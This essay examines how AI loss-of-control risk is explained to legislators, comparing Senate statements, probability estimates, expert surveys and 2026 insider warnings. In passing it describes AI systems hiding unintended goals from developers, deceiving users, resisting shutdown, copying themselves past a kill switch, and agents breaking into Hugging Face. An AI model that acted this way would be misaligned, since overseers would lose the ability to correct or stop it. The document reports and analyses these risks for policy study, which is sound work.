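Even a complete explanation can fail if it starts too far from what the listener knows. Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's conclusion. García Martínez quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that people whose explanations fail have usually gone "one step back, when they need to take two or more".

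Suppose an advocate tells an MP that AI systems have schemed against their developers. A safety researcher can infer why in a few steps. Training can give a system aims that nobody chose. A system that plans ahead can work out that its developers would remove those aims if they noticed them, so it has a reason to hide them. An MP who knows AI only as a program that answers questions doesn't know these steps, and may instead imagine something more familiar, such as a machine that has become conscious or evil.

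García Martínez encountered this belief in her briefings. She replies that a system can scheme simply because it correctly infers that its developer's intended strategy is not the best way to achieve its own long-term goals. Her reply shows that the argument does not depend on consciousness or malice, but it assumes that the system has long-term goals of its own. A careful listener would ask where those goals came from, and the advocate would have to go back to explaining how training works.

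Advocates often have to go back that far anyway. García Martínez found parliamentarians very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to do so. She also quotes an American advocate who, in February 2025, met a member of Congress who did not know that people cannot simply look inside a language model and read how it works. Two months later, the director of a congressional district office asked the same advocate for material explaining what a data centre is.

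Poor experiences with chatbots were another obstacle. A staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". She describes this view as relatively common. Someone who thinks AI is this limited will not worry that it might outsmart its developers. The staffer was partly misinformed about what the models could already do, and a better example might have helped. But the argument also depends on a forecast that AI will become far more capable, and experts disagree about that. In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

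One parliamentarian trusted companies to police themselves, saying that the board would stop a system that posed unacceptable risks because "That is what boards are for!" This is a fair expectation of a well-run company, and it challenges the fourth step of the argument, that competition leads companies to deploy dangerous systems. García Martínez responds by asking whether boards always prevent harm, but the companies' safety frameworks offer more specific evidence. In SaferAI's assessment, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most qualified important commitments, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found it unclear who makes the final decision. A board might still act without a written commitment, but these findings would give the parliamentarian something to examine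 besides the general reputation of boards.

Other listeners accepted the danger but doubted that the remedy would work. They told García Martínez that a society unable to keep videos of suicides off the internet could hardly manage something as powerful as AI. Repeating the threat model does not answer this objection, because the objection is about what governments can do.

### Two statements to the Senate, December 2023

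In late 2023 the US Senate held nine AI Insight Forums, each with more than 20 specialists instead of the three or so witnesses at an ordinary hearing. According to Wagstaff, only senators and their staff could watch. The 6 December forum was about "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", and two participants' written statements show how much of the loss-of-control argument reached the senators on paper.

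Bourgon (2023) wrote as chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He claims that once scientists automate a task such as chess, AI systems soon surpass people at it permanently, and he expects the same to happen with scientific research, persuasion and strategies for gaining power. He concludes that if developers build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved the alignment problem, the most likely outcome is human extinction. The table compares his reasoning from that claim to this conclusion with the five steps of the loss-of-control argument.

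| Step | What Bourgon provides | What he leaves to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train AI systems and cannot fully predict them | A clear account: developers "grow" these systems, and see only trillions of numbers when they look inside | Nothing essential |
| Training may instil unintended goals | His institute's judgement that the problem is nowhere near solved after more than a decade of research | How training produces a wrong goal, or an example of one |
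| A capable system has reason to resist correction | An analogy: humans drove other species extinct without hostility, because their goals conflicted | Why an AI system's goals would conflict with ours, and why it would resist being switched off |
| Companies deploy systems because they compete | The huge financial incentive to continue, and the weakness of voluntary commitments | How competition leads to the deployment of a particular dangerous system |
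| People cannot regain control | Hinton's remark that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones | How an AI system would defeat attempts to stop it |

The largest gaps are in the third and fifth steps. A senator could agree that nobody understands these systems and still wonder why one would pursue a goal that harms people, or how software could kill everyone. Bourgon had room to say more, but he used about half of his five pages for remedies, including licences for developers, mandatory tests, a registry of advanced chips and an international coalition against building smarter-than-human AI. This left his most alarming claim with the least support, though it was probably a sensible choice for an audience that asks for draft bills.

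Omaar (2023), speaking for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, lists three ways in which very advanced AI could hypothetically cause an existential catastrophe. Developers could build a system that misbehaves by accident, malicious people could misuse one, or AI could upset the balance between states, for example by helping one nuclear power find another's weapons. She criticises the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had popularised in a newspaper article, because she thinks such religious language polarises the debate and hinders serious work on the risks. She compares the alarm with earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

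If a senator took this as a reply to Bourgon, much of it would not address his argument. He never uses the phrase "God-like AI", and his argument requires only systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Omaar also classes misalignment as an accident, and her example is a system that launches weapons, or refuses to launch them, against its makers' wishes. Bourgon has in mind a system that competently pursues the wrong goal by whatever means it finds, but a reader of Omaar's example could conclude that keeping AI away from weapons would be enough. The collider comparison shows that people have feared new technology without cause, but Omaar does not discuss Bourgon's worry that developers cannot explain how their own systems work. She was not necessarily confused about any of these points, since both statements were prepared for the forum and hers appears to answer Hogarth's article.

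She identifies one real weakness in the other side's case. She cites a survey of experts on existential risk from AI which found that it was no longer clear which scenarios they considered most plausible, and she argues that understanding the possible threats better is one of the most necessary tasks. Bourgon does not explain how an AI system would take control, which supports her point.

Bourgon and Omaar differ most over what to do while experts disagree, and better explanation alone would not resolve that. Bourgon wants governments to prevent smarter-than-human AI until there is a broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Omaar thinks policymakers cannot know which experts are right. She proposes an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define AGI, develop tests for it, raise the alarm if anyone built it and prepare a response. Her plan depends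 on having time to respond after the alarm. Bourgon expects loss of control soon after such systems become possible, so in his view the alarm would probably come too late. Neither statement includes an estimate of how much time there would be, which a senator would need to choose between the two proposals.

This kind of disagreement can persist among people who accept the same facts. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, describes three ways to read the evidence on AI and cyberattacks. People who regard AI as hype consider the danger overrated. Those who see it as a normal technology expect defences to spread over the next couple of decades and keep the problem manageable. Those who expect superintelligence fear that sophisticated attacks will soon be beyond human control, and want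 a radically new approach to regulation. An adviser trying to persuade the second group would need to address its doubt that attackers will outpace defenders, rather than explain again how AI systems learn.

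## What does a probability of catastrophe tell a policymaker?

The best-known estimates of AI risk come from a few scientists and company leaders, and the press tends to list these estimates together. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* includes four, from Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and whose estimate alarmed many people in September 2026.

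| Speaker | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20 percent | AI causes human extinction | None in Axios; three decades in a BBC radio interview of December 2024 |
| Amodei | 25 percent | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Hubinger | Over 10 percent | Human extinction | The next decade |
| Musk | Up to 20 percent | Apparently extinction | None |

Amodei's figure is the highest, but his event is the most vaguely defined and could include outcomes that most people would survive, such as a lasting dictatorship. Hubinger's figure looks like the lowest but may be the most alarming, because it covers only ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10 percent chance of extinction in one decade would grow to 27 percent over three decades, well above Hinton's range. The yearly risk may not stay constant, but a policymaker who ranks these people by their percentages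 could easily misjudge which of them are more worried.

### One estimate taken apart

None of those four figures comes with its reasoning. The best-known estimate that does is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which splits one version of the loss-of-control argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each premise's probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six gives the probability that all of them are true. The last column shows the result if the third premise is twice as likely as Carlsmith thought.

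| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | With the third premise at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 41.6% |
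| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% | 27.0% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 10.3% |

Doubling the probability of one premise doubles the final estimate. Someone who reports 10 percent may therefore agree with Carlsmith about everything except how hard it is to build a safe system, and a policymaker could ask about that point.

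People can also reach the same total for opposite reasons, and the total alone does not reveal the disagreement. Suppose two advisers accept all of Carlsmith's numbers except the third and the fifth. The first adviser thinks safe systems will probably be much harder to build than unsafe ones (80 percent) but expects people to contain the failures (a 20 percent chance that they can't). The second expects developers to manage the design problem (20 percent) but doubts that anyone could recover from a trillion-dollar failure (80 percent). Both arrive at 5.1 percent. The first has most reason to want research on alignment and tests that a system must pass before release. The second would put more into incident reporting, backup systems for power grids and banks, and legal authority to shut AI systems down, though the cost of each measure matters too.

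The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got an overall estimate of 3 percent, which he later adjusted to about 4. He differed from Carlsmith mainly in being more optimistic about possible remedies.

In May 2022, Carlsmith revised his estimate to more than 10 percent. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises had changed. He had warned from the start that the numbers were unstable. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. He offered numbers anyway because he thought a phrase like "significant risk" would make it harder for people to disagree productively.

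A long chain of premises also tends to produce a low number. Carlsmith points out that people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the total. He also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the breakdown biases readers towards low estimates because it frames the question as how humanity avoids a catastrophe. Eli would instead ask how humanity reaches a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Several things have to go right to reach that state, so multiplying their probabilities lowers the estimated chance of safety.

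*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong this effect can be. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper examines a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to hold. Reaching 95 percent confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3 percent confidence in each part. With 95 percent confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would be only about 70 percent. An official who receives a multi-step estimate, whether from a worried researcher or a company defending its product, should therefore check which conclusion needs every step to be true.

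### What surveys of experts measure

If individual estimates are this unstable, a policymaker might prefer to ask many experts. The largest attempt came from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In early 2024 it released the answers of 2,778 people who had presented or published at leading AI venues. Half of them gave at least a 5 percent probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. News outlets reported this as a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

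Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the perspective of people who already feared a catastrophe. Some asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Such an assumption can change an estimate considerably. In Carlsmith's argument, assuming the first premise is true raises the result from about 5 percent to about 8 percent.

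Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because its questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is useful to know, and the survey does show that the worry extends well beyond a few famous people. But only about one in seven of the invited researchers took part, and Dietterich doubts that most of those who did analyzed the risk carefully. The 5 percent figure indicates concern but does not distinguish one threat from another.

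An MIT-led project, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), tried to do better by asking 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk separately. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous answers and reasons. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and organisations took no further measures against AI risk.

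That result sounds far worse than the AI Impacts survey, largely because the word "catastrophic" covers much more. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, caused over $100 billion in financial losses, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, so an AI-related loss smaller than Katrina's could count. The experts might have had very different disasters in mind when considering the same risk.

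The 18 figures are also easy to combine incorrectly. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent likely. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of conclusion because they did not ask for a combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. They add that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than trained forecasters do, and that the experts rated only risks in their own fields, which may especially worry them.

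The study's comparison between two scenarios is more useful to a government. In the second, governments and organisations take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe falls from 21 to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17 to 7 percent for competition between AI developers or states. It falls less, from 18 to 11 percent, for power centralization, in which AI concentrates wealth and control in a few hands. These differences suggest where the experts think policy could help. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the steps, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

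Averages can also hide disagreement. If nine experts put a risk at 0.1 percent and a tenth says 50 percent, their average is about 5 percent, which none of them believes. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, similarly argues that when each step in a Carlsmith-style chain is uncertain across several orders of magnitude, a few very high combinations can dominate the mean. Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to show policymakers and other readers the whole spread of possible values. The Delphi experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the catastrophic end of the scale.

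### Forecasters who argued and stayed apart

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether argument could narrow such disagreements. The 169 participants included experts on AI or other dangers, and superforecasters, who have an unusually accurate record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for persuading one another.

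The groups finished far apart, and few people changed their minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, reports the forecasts for human extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert gave a probability of 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less.

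These figures are much lower than those of the Delphi study, but they are again for different events. Saeri and colleagues note that a catastrophe short of extinction had to kill about 800 million people to count in the tournament, compared with one million in their own study. They put comparable tournament forecasts for 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. The experts and the superforecasters did about equally well, and both underestimated AI progress. A policymaker therefore can't use that record to choose between 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The shared mistake is a reason to expect powerful systems sooner, which bears on Carlsmith's first premise. It provides little evidence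 about whether those systems would seek power or whether people could stop them.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a more focused exchange. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The worried participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent, and neither side moved much towards the other.

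The participants also looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would bring their estimates closer. Even one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. A policymaker who waits for the two camps to agree on a number could wait a long time.

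The gap between the sceptics and the worried group shrank when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years. For severe harm over that period, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. Much of the dispute may therefore be about how soon the danger will arrive. That matters a great deal for policy because a government with centuries to prepare could learn from smaller accidents first.

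### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and all three fail for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. Nothing similar enough to an AI catastrophe has happened, and we can learn very little from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones, but AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and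 Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that even a good track record on ordinary questions can't reveal whether a forecaster overstates the risk of extinction. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another is just as good, except that she never gives a probability below 1 percent, so she exaggerates every very rare danger. Under a standard scoring formula, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many people overstate the risk of extinction, partly because those who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers or to forecast AI risk.

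Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue on democratic grounds that a government that restricts what people may build or publish, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people reasons they can examine. In their view, an expert's guess of 10 percent is not such a reason. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

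The argument about track records is convincing, and the tournament's follow-up supports it, because equal accuracy on short-term questions did not resolve the long-term dispute. But the follow-up weakens another of their claims, that anyone who uses the estimates at all should prefer those of forecasting experts to those of AI experts.

Critics reply that a government can't avoid the judgement by refusing to state a number. Carlsmith observes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when nobody makes a forecast. Suppose a $10 billion safety measure would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Counting only money, the measure pays for itself if the disaster is more than 2 percent likely. A finance minister who accepts those figures but rejects the measure as a waste of money is acting as if the probability were below 2 percent.

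This reply has limits, because the minister may have other reasons to refuse, such as people's rights or an unfair distribution of the costs, and the claim that the measure would halve the risk is itself a guess. An implied number is also no more accurate than a stated one. The example still shows how to make an estimate useful. A commenter on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus argues that p(doom) matters only in relation to specific decisions, and so recommends starting with the threshold at which a decision would change. If the threshold is 2 percent, the minister needs to know whether the risk is closer to 3 percent or 0.4 percent, but not whether it is 10 or 20 percent.

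Unreliable estimates are also a problem for people who oppose restrictions. On Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, formerly called AI Snake Oil, reader Aryeh Englander asks how they can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk. He adds that a sensible policy should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom, so their essay doesn't examine whether forecasters might underestimate the danger. Someone who thinks the burden lies with companies that may endanger everyone would reject that starting point, and better forecasting would not settle the disagreement.

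Another reader asks what people assume about the government's own behaviour when they give a p(doom). If astronomers were certain that people would deflect an approaching asteroid, they could put the risk of extinction near zero, but cancelling the deflection mission on that basis would be absurd. Similarly, an adviser may give a low probability of AI catastrophe because she expects strict regulation, and a minister who then concludes that regulation is unnecessary has misunderstood her. The Delphi study's two scenarios partly solve this problem. However, the reader doubts that anyone can define a scenario without AI safety work, because companies also need their systems to do what customers want.

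### How people take words and numbers about uncertainty

If advocates call the risk "serious" instead of giving a number, policymakers may each assume a different probability. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 an American intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official told him he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. He proposed tying each phrase to a range of percentages.

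Kent's story applies to AI policy better than most research on the subject because it concerns officials who had to act on the estimate. But it is only one episode, and a percentage would have removed most of the confusion in 1951 because everyone involved knew what an attack on Yugoslavia was. A percentage clears up less about AI risk when one listener takes "catastrophe" to mean human extinction and another takes it to mean a large financial loss.

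The same probability can also mean different things to different people. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this bewildered experts, and say they would use the label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. According to Axios, 10 percent can be shorthand inside an AI company for great uncertainty about a new technology, while most people compare it with a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

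The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigns fixed meanings to the phrases it uses for probability. "Very likely", for instance, means a probability above 90 percent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that volunteers tended to read these phrases as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase helped. A later study in 24 countries found the same pattern.

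Those readers were members of the public, although Kent's experience suggests that officials would have similar trouble with the words. If the pattern holds for AI, a minister who reads that extinction is "very unlikely" may imagine a higher probability than the writer meant. Adding a number would correct that, but the climate panel's ranges come from a joint assessment of a large body of evidence. An advocate who puts "10 percent" beside "unlikely" may be relying on only one person's judgement, and the format could make the estimate look better founded than it is.

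Many advisers worry that listeners will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments on this question, including one on the BBC News website, with more than 5,000 people in total. When the researchers added a numerical range to a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, trust fell only slightly. It fell more when they said in words that the figure was uncertain. This is mildly encouraging for someone who wants to give a range with an estimate of AI risk. But statisticians can measure unemployment with narrow margins of error, and a minister may react differently to a range of 1 to 40 percent for an event that has never happened.

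Barrett and colleagues consider a closer case, company executives who must decide whether to release an AI system and may have little technical background. They recommend showing confidence visually where possible. For an estimate like Carlsmith's, that could be a diagram of the six premises with a range marked on each. An official could then point to the premise she doubts and ask about it.

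## When are warnings from scientists and AI companies believed, and when are they doubted?

Policymakers who cannot check an argument can still judge the person making it by asking whether he knows the subject, what he gains if they believe him, and whether other experts agree. People do this whenever they follow a doctor's advice, and officials could hardly work otherwise. But a policymaker who believes a claim only because of who made it has no answer when someone attacks that person's motives.

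### One sentence and its signatories

In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

García Martínez describes using the statement with British parliamentarians. She expected them to reply "How so?" if she simply told them that AI could cause extinction, and as a campaign group's policy adviser she felt she lacked the authority to convince them. So she quoted the statement and showed them the list of signatories, explaining who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and pointing out the company heads. Sometimes a parliamentarian scanning the page would remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Some were uneasy that the people building the technology had signed. She told them she had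 felt the same and had wondered what was behind the concern, then began explaining how developers build AI.

Here people listened to the argument because of the names, which is a reasonable use of authority with someone who has 45 minutes to spare. Her account can't show how much the list contributed, because she didn't compare these meetings with any where she left it out.

On its own, the statement doesn't explain how a catastrophe would happen, and the signatories may not all fear the same thing. It is also compatible with almost any policy. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated its words in a September 2023 speech. Kayser-Bril (2026) notes in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence,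 cited the same statement at the US Capitol in April 2026.

The people on the list also have different kinds of authority. Gates is famous for building a software company, and Hinton won his Nobel Prize, a year after signing, for research on neural networks. That research makes Hinton well qualified to judge the first step of the loss-of-control argument, that developers train AI systems without fully understanding the result. It gives him no special knowledge of how companies behave under competition or whether governments could shut down a system that resisted. A listener who has to rely on experts can at least ask which steps their expertise covers.

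### A report that gives its reasons

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives officials much more to examine. Bengio chairs it, and a team of more than 30 people writes it. Outside specialists review early drafts, and a later draft goes to companies, civil society groups, senior scientists and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominating countries includes China, India and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide how to use it. They make no policy recommendations.

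They deal with disagreement partly by involving people who disagree. Sayash Kapoor, who thinks probabilities of extinction are too unreliable for policy, is in the writing group. His co-author Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser, as are Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey, and Hinton. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent any contributor's views, so their involvement does not mean they endorse it.

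Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge where the evidence is uncertain, saying that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

An official who doubts that people could lose control of AI can read an eight-page chapter on the conditions that would have to hold for this to happen, the relevant experiments and their weaknesses. This is a better basis for belief than a signed statement, although the chapter still lacks a detailed account of how a catastrophe would unfold.

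A suspicious reader could object that Bengio signed the 2023 statement and has final responsibility for the text. The sceptics among the contributors make a slanted report less likely, but the writers can reject their comments. The 2026 edition also drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. People who think talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms could cite this as an example, though the new edition still covers scams, sexual images made without consent, and lost jobs.

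Governments asked for the report, and some ministers use it publicly. The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI each wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition. Kanishka Narayan wrote about trust, adoption and prosperity, and Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote about inclusion and fair access to computing power, but neither mentioned loss of control.

Citing the report's previous edition at the Munich Security Conference in 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. In the passage García Martínez quotes, he doesn't explain how that would happen. She recommends his speech to other advocates as one more authority to cite. By then, the report's explanation of loss of control had been left out, and what remained was a conclusion with another respected name attached. It is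 hard to know whether the report has changed any minister's decisions, since a foreword or a speech shows only that the minister was willing to be associated with it.

### September 2026

In September 2026 the warnings came from people inside the AI companies and reached far more people. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model. In a post that drew more than 115 million views, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

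The researcher's claims about Anthropic itself were more limited. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that the researcher considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the researcher had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but expected it to happen because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also suspected that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at the company justify pushing ahead.

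The next day Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. He gave his estimate of the risk of extinction and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen within the next few years.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who was joining its board, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless developers found more robust ways to align it. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. A warning deserves extra attention when it departs from the speaker's earlier, more hopeful view. Christiano's would deserve more if listeners also learned what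 had changed his mind.

Members of Congress responded to the warnings within days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens called for urgent action, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his existing bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Sanders announced legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and wrote that AI needed to flourish.

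These proposals differ greatly, and the warnings did little to help lawmakers choose among them. Coxon and Hubinger gave an outcome, a date and a probability, and explained why companies keep going. But they did not explain, at least in the posts that made the news, why an AI system would kill people or what might stop it. A kill switch, for example, would achieve little if the system could copy itself to other computers before anyone noticed a problem.

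The warnings made at least one senior lawmaker more sceptical. The top Democrat on a congressional committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. Most predictions of the end of the world have been false, so distrusting them is sensible for someone who has no time to look further. But a lawmaker who does this would dismiss Coxon's prediction even if it were right, and this one, as quoted, did not dispute any step of the argument. The lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because it would be a waste for their own staff to learn the subject when the committee could "do that work for me". The lawmaker would then be relying on a different authority, though one with time to hear both sides.

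On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow AI development. Four days later Sanders held a private briefing for members of Congress with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). House Speaker Mike Johnson instead wanted Congress to meet the top AI executives (The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*).

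Each choice of speaker has a drawback. Executives know the most about unreleased models but also have the most money at stake. Sanders's guests had no AI company to promote, but they were not neutral, since Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Cotra had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so she could offer more than her general judgement.

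Only one Republican senator, John Kennedy of Louisiana, attended in September, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays reporting by NBC News. In April, Semafor's *Senators question Warsh’s case for rate cuts* (2026) quoted Kennedy as worrying that promises of higher productivity from AI were "a bunch of hype by people who want to sell stock". He was talking about the economy, and his attendance in September doesn't show what he thought of the danger.

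NDTV Profit's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that when Hinton was asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." It also quotes him telling reporters afterwards that AI is now designing better AI and will "get out of control unless we do something". That remark explains why AI progress is accelerating, but not why faster progress would end in loss of control.

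He may have explained that in the room, but nobody took minutes or sworn testimony, so people who weren't there have no record to consult. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) makes the same complaint about the Senate's 2023 AI Insight Forums. A closed meeting may let senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, but everyone else has to rely on what the speakers choose to repeat outside, which in this case was mostly a deadline. President Trump largely rejected the alarm.

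### Is it marketing?

Hubinger posted his reply weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Axios reports that people widely saw it as either a public relations disaster or deliberate "fear marketing". The suspicion of marketing makes some sense, because a technology that could end the world must be very powerful, and investors value powerful technology. But Hubinger also said that the company had no plan for controlling its most ambitious product, which gives investors a reason not to buy shares.

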